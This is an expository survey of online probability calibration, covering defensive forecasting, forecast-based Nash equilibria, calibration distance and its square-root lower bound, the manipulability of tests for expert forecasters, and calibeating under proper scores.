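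Now suppose the sceptic must say each morning how many tickets $S(p)$ to buy at every possible price $p$, and that $S$ is continuous. The forecaster announces a price at which the sceptic would buy nothing. If there is no such price, $S$ is always positive or always negative, and the forecaster announces 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. In every case the sceptic's capital does not grow, whatever the weather. *Defensive Forecasting* can therefore turn any law of probability that has a continuous betting test into a forecasting method that obeys it.

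A sceptic who bought a ticket at every price below 0.5 and sold one at every other price would win at least 0.5 a day from a deterministic forecaster facing the adversary above. The theorem excludes this strategy because it is discontinuous at 0.5. In a 2006 talk, *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk called continuity and randomisation "two very natural 'cheats'" for getting around Dawid's example.

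To get calibrated forecasts, Vovk and colleagues use a sceptic whose bet is

$$S(p)=\sum_{i}e^{-(p-p_i)^2/4\sigma^2}(a_i-p_i),$$

where the sum runs over past days. This is the accumulated correction again, with weights that fade smoothly as the forecasts move apart. They find a zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, the forecasts were almost the same as those from Laplace's rule, which follows the overall frequency so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, they fell fairly quickly. They rose again when 1,000 ones came next, but lingered near 0.5 on the way. The method had no model of a changing coin.

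*Predictions as statements and decisions* relates the theorem to an earlier lemma by Leonid Levin on tests of randomness, and credits the 2004 game version to Takemura. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theorem to vector outcomes.

### Leaky forecasts and Nash equilibria

Foster and Hart call a forecasting method "leaky" if its guarantee survives when the other player sees today's forecast before acting. Every deterministic method with a guarantee against all sequences is leaky, since an opponent can already compute its forecasts. Foster's 1999 rule randomises, but it is also leaky for smooth calibration because it draws between two forecasts so close together that the pooled score barely separates them.

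A leaked forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose the outcome is always $g(c)$ when the forecast is $c$, for some continuous function $g$. On days with forecasts near $c$, the average outcome is near $g(c)$, and a smoothly calibrated forecaster's forecasts must be close to that average. Most forecasts must therefore be close to a fixed point of $g$, where $g(c)=c$.

In a repeated game, this leads to Nash equilibria:

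1. Before each round, a public deterministic rule forecasts a mixed strategy for every player.
2. Each player chooses a nearly best reply to the strategies forecast for the others. The replies must vary continuously with the forecast, so a player close to indifference mixes between moves.
3. Over many rounds with similar forecasts, the frequencies of the players' moves match their replies, and calibration makes the forecasts match these frequencies.
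4. The forecast is therefore close to the players' replies to it, so each player is nearly making a best reply to what the others are doing.

In Foster and Vohra's earlier result, each player used a separate, hidden forecast, and only the long-run average of play had to approach a correlated equilibrium. Here all players see the same forecast and then randomise independently, which rules out correlation within a round. Foster and Hart prove that the proportion of rounds in which the players' mixed strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium tends to one. No player needs to know the others' payoffs. Play can still move from one equilibrium to another, so Kakade and Foster show only that the overall frequencies of play approach an average of approximate Nash equilibria. The time their method needs grows exponentially with the number of players and moves.

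Nash play can be worse for the players. In Shapley's game, both earn less in the only Nash equilibrium than in the umpire's correlated equilibrium.

### Announcing two forecasts

Gupta and Ramdas's forecaster announces two neighbouring forecasts and is scored on the one closer to the outcome. It can be calibrated, even under the ordinary calibration error, when the adversary sees both forecasts in advance. The part of the error that does not come from rounding falls like $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for the best forecasts hidden from the adversary.

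In betting terms, such a forecaster might act as a bookmaker, buying tickets on rain at 69.5 cents and selling them at 70.5 cents instead of trading at a single price. Gupta and Ramdas call the game "the power of two choices", a name from computer science. If each of $n$ balls goes into one of $n$ bins at random, the fullest bin holds roughly $\log n$ balls. Putting each ball into the emptier of two random bins reduces this to roughly $\log\log n$. The forecaster likewise puts each day into whichever of two groups that day will help.

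### The distance to a calibrated record

A two-forecast method also leads to a very simple one-forecast method if the score is the calibration distance, which is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would, with hindsight, make them perfectly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, proposed such a distance for predictions about a fixed population, and Qiao and Zheng adapted it to forecasting day by day.

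In 10,000 days of alternating between 50.01% and 49.99%, the cumulative calibration error is 5,001. But changing every forecast to 50% would make the record perfectly calibrated, and each forecast would move by only 0.0001, so the calibration distance is at most 1. The distance never exceeds the cumulative calibration error, because replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days it was given makes any record perfectly calibrated, and the total change equals that error.

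Qiao and Zheng proved by a minimax argument that some forecaster can keep the expected distance to order $\sqrt T$, but solving their game directly is hopeless. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, replaced it with a deterministic rule. The forecaster uses the grid $0,1/m,\dots,1$ and keeps an imaginary record alongside the real one:

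1. In the imaginary record, find two neighbouring forecasts such that it has not rained too rarely for the lower one or too often for the upper one.
2. Announce either of them.
3. After seeing the weather, enter the upper forecast in the imaginary record if it rained and the lower one if it stayed dry.

As in Gupta and Ramdas's game, each entry offsets an earlier error, so no forecast in the imaginary record is ever off by more than one rainy day. Its cumulative calibration error is at most $m+1$. The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most $1/m$ a day, so the calibration distance of the real record is at most

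$$\frac Tm+m+1.$$

Choosing $m=\sqrt T$ gives a bound of $2\sqrt T+1$ on the distance. Over 10,000 days, this means the forecaster announces whole percentages and the distance is at most 201, or about 0.02 a day. The bound grows more slowly than the $T^{0.54389}$ that an adversary can force in the ordinary cumulative error.

### Why the square root cannot be improved

Recent work on rates uses a cumulative version of weak calibration called smooth calibration error. It is the largest value of $\sum_t f(c_t)(a_t-c_t)$ over all functions $f$ whose values and slopes all lie between $-1$ and 1. The calibration distance is at least half the smooth calibration error and at most twice that error plus a term of order $\sqrt T$.

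Qiao and Zheng found that the expected calibration distance against a fair coin can be as low as order $(\log T)^{3/2}$, even though the number of rainy days typically differs from $T/2$ by order $\sqrt T$. If it has rained too often, the forecaster can announce slightly more than 50% until the surplus has gone, and these forecasts count as almost the same as 50% in the pooled score. Their adversary could still force an error of order $T^{1/3}$ by stopping the coin tosses at the right moment and repeating one outcome, which left a gap between the lower and upper bounds.

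Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, closed this gap with a proof that the AI model GPT-6 Astra helped to develop. Their adversary makes the forecaster's corrections expensive. Let $S$ be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and let $r=\sqrt T/3$. While $S$ is between $-r$ and $r$, it rains with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{S}{4r}.$$

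The adversary makes every day rainy once $S$ reaches $r$, and every day dry once $S$ reaches $-r$. No forecast can then bring $S$ back towards zero, and the smooth calibration error is at least $r$.

To avoid this, the forecaster has to keep removing surpluses by announcing more than the chance of rain. A surplus raises that chance above 50%, so the forecasts that are too high are also above 50%. The function $f(c)=\frac12-c$ detects this pattern. The next table compares the calibration error, measured by this $f$, from removing one surplus rainy day against a fair coin and against the new adversary when $S$ is near $r/2$, where the chance of rain is 62.5%.

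| Forecast too high by | Days needed | Cost against a fair coin | Cost against the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.135 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.126 |

The forecaster can make the loss from correcting negligible against the coin by correcting slowly, but against the new adversary this loss never falls below 0.125. Random weather keeps creating surpluses and shortfalls, which add at least $3/16$ a day to the expected value of $S^2$ before any correction. Removing them over $T$ days causes a loss of order $T/r$. Raising the threshold $r$ makes reaching it worse for the forecaster but reduces the loss from corrections, and the two effects balance when $r$ is of order $\sqrt T$.

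Ji and Gu conclude that every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least $\frac{9}{155}\sqrt T$ against this adversary. An oblivious adversary can force the same lower bound by simulating the whole game in advance against the forecaster's average forecasts. Averaging removes the randomness that the forecaster needs to keep the ordinary calibration error low, but it never increases the scores used in this proof.

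For the calibration distance, the lower bound is half as large. Over a million days, an adversary can force an expected distance of at least 29, and the deterministic rule above guarantees a distance of at most 2,001. The best growth rate is therefore $\sqrt T$, but the best constant could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 2.

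## What a calibrated record says about the forecaster

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. A good calibration score therefore does not distinguish this forecaster from one who knows the true probability of rain each day. Anyone who uses calibration to pick experts may choose someone who only adjusts forecasts to offset past errors, and the obvious remedy is a stricter test.

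### Checking rules

Suppose the weather alternates between two dry days and two rainy days, giving the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. It rains on half of all days, so the forecaster is calibrated. It also rains on half of the even days, half of the odd days and half of the days that follow a rainy day. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecaster fails a check on those days. Foster and Vohra use this sequence to show that a few checks can miss a simple pattern.

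A checking rule decides each day, from the weather so far, whether to include the next day. The forecaster passes if the average forecast on the included days approaches the frequency of rain on those days. Lehrer proved in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) that for any countable list of checking rules, some forecasting method passes all of them on every sequence of weather. The list can contain every rule a computer program could apply. Lehrer's rules may also check conditional forecasts, such as the chance of snow given that the day is not dry.

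The proof uses approachability, with one coordinate for each rule. With a finite list of rules and two kinds of weather, Lehrer's method comes down to three steps a day:

1. Find the rules that include today.
2. For each of them, take the frequency of rain minus the average forecast on the days included so far, and divide it by the number of included days, counting today. Add up the results.
3. Announce 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. If it is zero, any forecast will do.

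This forecaster passes every rule on the list while announcing rain or dry weather with certainty nearly every day.

The method is deterministic, so an adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The method still passes, because no rule on the list picks out those days. Lehrer notes that a method that passes all computable rules cannot be computable. If it were, "include the days on which this method announces less than 0.5" would be a computable rule, and the adversary could make the method fail.

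Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, also split each rule's days by forecast, for example into even days with a forecast between 60% and 70%. The forecaster must then randomise, but can still pass any countable list of rules. According to Foster and Vohra, passing all of the uncountably many possible rules would ensure that the forecasts eventually agree with future outcomes, whereas calibration only compares them with past ones.

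Checking rules test only frequencies, but probability theory has other consequences. For example, the law of the iterated logarithm describes how far the number of heads in a long series of fair coin tosses will stray from half the number of tosses. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, test for these consequences by treating each test as a strategy for the betting sceptic described in the last section. The forecaster fails if the sceptic's capital grows without limit.

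A sceptic who divides the initial capital among countably many betting strategies will become infinitely rich if any one of them makes unlimited money. Vovk and Shafer use the minimax theorem to show that a forecaster who randomises can almost surely prevent the sceptic from becoming infinitely rich. Unlike the deterministic method in *Defensive Forecasting*, their method works even if the sceptic's bets change abruptly at a forecast of 0.5. They concede that combining many strategies has a practical drawback, because the combined capital grows more slowly than that of the successful strategy.

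### Passing any test that ends

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to tests of any form. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The test ends after a fixed number of days with a pass or a fail.
- A forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever those probabilities are.

If so, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, on every sequence of outcomes.

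A one-day test with $\varepsilon = 5\%$ may fail a forecast of 3% if it rains. But it must pass a forecast of 50% in any weather, because rain and dry weather each have a 50% chance if that forecast is correct. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by announcing 50%. A five-day test can be slightly stricter. If the true probability is 50% every day, each sequence of weather has a probability of $1/32$, or about 3%, so the test may fail a constant forecast of 50% on one sequence, such as five rainy days. The ignorant forecaster then needs a better method than announcing 50% every day.

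If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could announce them and pass the test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. By the minimax theorem, which Hart's proof also uses, some randomised method therefore does equally well without knowing them. Sandroni uses Ky Fan's version of the theorem, which allows for infinitely many possible forecasts.

The assumption that protects genuine experts therefore also lets the ignorant forecaster pass. Foster and Vohra point out that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and this mixture also satisfies the two assumptions. They also consider comparing the forecaster's average score with the lowest score the weather allows, but the tester would have to know how predictable the weather is.

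### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Foster and Vohra describe several ways around Sandroni's theorem, each of which gives something up. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg's 2006 test has no time limit and requires the complete forecasting method, including its forecasts for weather that never occurs. This method assigns a probability to every set of infinite weather sequences. For each method, the test specifies a set that has probability one under that method but probability zero under almost all others, in a topological sense. The forecaster passes if the actual weather sequence is in this set.

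Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni found that an ignorant forecaster could pass the original version of this test by choosing a method at random. Dekel and Feinberg's modified version prevents this, but their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

Olszewski and Sandroni also designed a test that fails an ignorant forecaster after finitely many days, although no forecaster ever gets a final pass. The number of days depends on the forecaster and can be enormous. Tests of this kind require the forecasts that the forecaster would have made if the weather had been different. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any Borel test that doesn't use those forecasts, even one with no time limit. Borel tests include any test likely to arise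 in practice.

Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra instead limited the forecaster's computing power. Their 2009 test treats the weather as the digits of a large number followed by a list of its factors. A forecaster fails if they did not give the correct factors a high probability when those factors appeared. The factors can be checked quickly by multiplying them, but no known method finds the factors of large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer. A forecaster who knows how nature produces the digits can pass, but one who doesn't would have to factor the number. Sandroni's forecaster can still pass in principle, but only by doing far more computation than it takes to run the test.

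A tester can also rule out some kinds of weather in advance. In a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues, the forecaster must name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies precisely. The test exposes ignorant forecasters if the weather is learnable in this way, but it may fail someone who correctly describes weather that isn't.

Another approach, from Feinberg and Colin Stewart, is to test several forecasters together by checking whether each one is calibrated on the days when the others made particular forecasts. If one of them is a genuine expert, an ignorant forecaster who cannot predict the expert's forecasts does not know what the test will be. But Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all pass such tests without coordinating.

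### Calibration and refinement

Even when no test can certify an expert, a score can show which of two forecasters did better on the same days. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score for this. It is the sum of the squared calibration error $Q_T$ and the refinement, which is the average variance of the weather among days with the same forecast.

Foster and Hart give an example in which rain usually lasts exactly two days. After the first rainy day the chance of rain is 90%, and after the second it is 10%. A forecaster who has noticed this gives different forecasts in the two cases, and the variance within each group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A forecaster who has not noticed might announce 50% in both cases, and because it rains on about half of these days, the variance is about 0.25. Both forecasters can be almost perfectly calibrated, but the first has much lower refinement because they know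 which days are alike.

Refinement depends only on how the forecasts group the days, whatever numbers the forecaster announces. Someone who announces 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one has a refinement of zero and a squared calibration error of 0.0625, which add up to a Brier score of 0.0625. If it rains on half the days, a calibrated forecast of 50% every day has a much worse Brier score of 0.25.

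Refinement can mislead if it is used alone. A forecaster who never repeats a forecast has a refinement of zero, because each group contains a single day. The Brier score avoids this problem, but no fixed score separates good forecasters from bad ones. If a fair coin decides the weather, even a forecaster who knows the coin is fair scores 0.25.

### Calibeating

A forecaster who switches to one of the calibration methods in the earlier sections has to ignore everything they know about the weather. Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can remove the calibration error without losing this knowledge. This is easy once the outcomes are known. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, we can change those forecasts to 40%. Correcting every forecast value this way leaves the groups of days unchanged and reduces the Brier score to the refinement. Foster and Hart use the term "calibeating"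 for achieving this reduction day by day, because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the old calibration error.

Their rule replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the ten-day record from the first section, the forecaster announced 0.25 on six days, and it rained on four of them. Suppose the weather on those six days came in the order below, and the new forecaster starts with 0.5.

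| Old forecast | New forecast | Weather | Old squared error | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | rain | 0.563 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | dry | 0.063 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | rain | 0.563 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | rain | 0.563 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | dry | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | rain | 0.563 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | **2.375** | **2.334** |

The gain is small here because the early averages are unreliable. On the four dry days with a forecast of 0.75, the new forecaster announces 0.5 once and then 0, reducing the total squared error from 2.25 to 0.25. Over all ten days, the Brier score falls from 0.4625 to 0.258, compared with a refinement of 0.133.

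The remaining excess disappears over time. Suppose the old forecaster uses some forecast for the $n$th time, and the new forecaster's error that day is $e$. The new forecaster's total squared error rises by $e^2$, while the group's sum of squared distances from its own average rises by $(1-\frac1n)e^2$. The difference is $e^2/n$, which is at most $1/n$. Adding up these differences for $m$ different forecasts over $T$ days shows that the new Brier score exceeds the old refinement by at most

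$$\frac mT\Bigl(1+\ln\frac Tm\Bigr).$$

With ten forecasts and 10,000 days, this is about 0.008. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the old forecasts. The old forecasts could even be labels such as "a nice day" instead of numbers, because the rule uses them only to group the days.

The new forecaster may still be badly calibrated. If the old forecast is always 50% and dry and rainy days alternate, the new forecast, a running average, is exactly 50% before each dry day and slightly lower before each rainy one. A forecaster can both calibeat and be calibrated by running a randomised method, such as forecast hedging, separately for each value of the old forecast. The new forecasts are then calibrated within every combination of old and new forecast, up to the coarseness of the grid.

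### The value of calibration to a decision-maker

*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* observes that the literature on testing does not specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is genuine. A traveller deciding whether to take an umbrella cares about the consequences, which the Brier score may not reflect. Each decision problem has its own score, which is the loss from taking the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. Such a score is proper, meaning that forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss.

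In 2026 Foster and Hart proved that a calibrated forecaster is also calibrated under every bounded proper score. Write $L(d,c)$ for the expected loss from acting on forecast $c$ when it rains with probability $d$. The extra loss caused by the wrong forecast splits into three parts:

$$L(d,c)-L(d,d)=\bigl[L(d,c)-L(c,c)\bigr]+\bigl[L(c,c)-L(c,d)\bigr]+\bigl[L(c,d)-L(d,d)\bigr].$$

The middle part is never positive, because $c$ is the best forecast when the true probability is $c$. In each of the other two parts, only the probability of rain changes, so if all losses lie between 0 and 1, each is at most $|c-d|$. The average extra loss over the whole record, with $d$ as the actual frequency of rain on the days given each forecast, is therefore at most twice the calibration error $K_T$.

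This extra loss is also the traveller's regret, which is how much less they would have lost by using the best fixed rule for turning forecasts into actions. Suppose that in the ten-day record the traveller takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 0.5, and loses one point for getting wet or for carrying the umbrella on a dry day. They lose eight points. They would have lost only two by taking the umbrella on the days with a forecast of 0.25 and leaving it at home on the others, so their regret is 0.6 points a day. Foster and Hart show that a forecasting method is calibrated under all bounded proper scores if and only if every decision-maker with bounded payoffs who uses its forecasts has no regret in the long run.

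The traveller can have no regret and still make poor decisions. If it rains on half the days and the forecast is always 50%, the traveller is wrong half the time. They have no regret because no rule based on that forecast would have done better, although a more informative forecast might have led to better decisions.

Calibeating does not carry over to other scores. Foster and Hart compare two perfectly calibrated forecasters over ten days, five of them rainy:

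| | Old forecaster | New forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 20% on five days, 80% on five | 50% on six days, 0% on two, 100% on two |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Spherical score | 0.1754 | 0.1757 |
| Traveller's mistakes | 2 | 3 |

The new forecaster calibeats the old one under the Brier score but does slightly worse under the spherical score, another bounded proper score. The traveller also makes one more mistake with the new forecasts. The new forecasts lose some of the information in the old ones, since it never rained on the days when the old forecast was 20% and the new one was 50%. A forecaster who is calibrated within every combination of old and new forecasts avoids this loss and calibeats the old one under every bounded proper score. The traveller's average payoff then improves by at least their regret from following the old forecasts.

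The running-average rule calibeats under every proper score that changes gradually with the forecast, but the traveller's score jumps at 50%. In the example with alternating weather, a traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the running average is 50% or above would be wrong every day.

### Calibeating rates and several forecasters

In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that calibeating is as hard as avoiding external regret on each group of days. Their forecaster runs a separate copy of a no-regret method for each old forecast, and the running-average rule is a special case. The cumulative excess over the old refinement is of order $m\log T$ for the Brier score and $\sqrt{mAT}$ for bounded proper scores in general, where $A$ is the number of possible outcomes. No method can improve on these rates in general. *Calibeating for general proper losses (2026)* gives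 an algorithm with regret of order $\log T$ for several families of scores at once, including the squared and logarithmic scores.

A forecaster may also want to calibeat several others at once. The running-average rule can group days by the combination of all their forecasts, but five forecasters with ten possible forecasts each have 100,000 combinations. Chen and colleagues calibeat each forecaster separately, then combine the results with a method that gives more weight to whichever has done best so far. With $N$ forecasters, the excess under the Brier score is of order $\log N+m\log T$, so it grows slowly as forecasters are added.

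For two outcomes, the new forecaster can also stay calibrated while keeping the optimal calibeating rate. The cumulative squared calibration error, $T\cdot Q_T$, is then at most of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. In Foster and Hart's earlier method, both this error and the calibeating excess were of order $T^{1/3}$ for a fixed $m$, so the new method calibeats faster but has a weaker guarantee of calibration. Since $K_T^2\le Q_T$, the new method ensures only that the ordinary calibration error, $K_T$, falls like $T^{-1/4}$, whereas the best methods for calibration alone achieve a rate slightly faster than $T^{-1/3}$.
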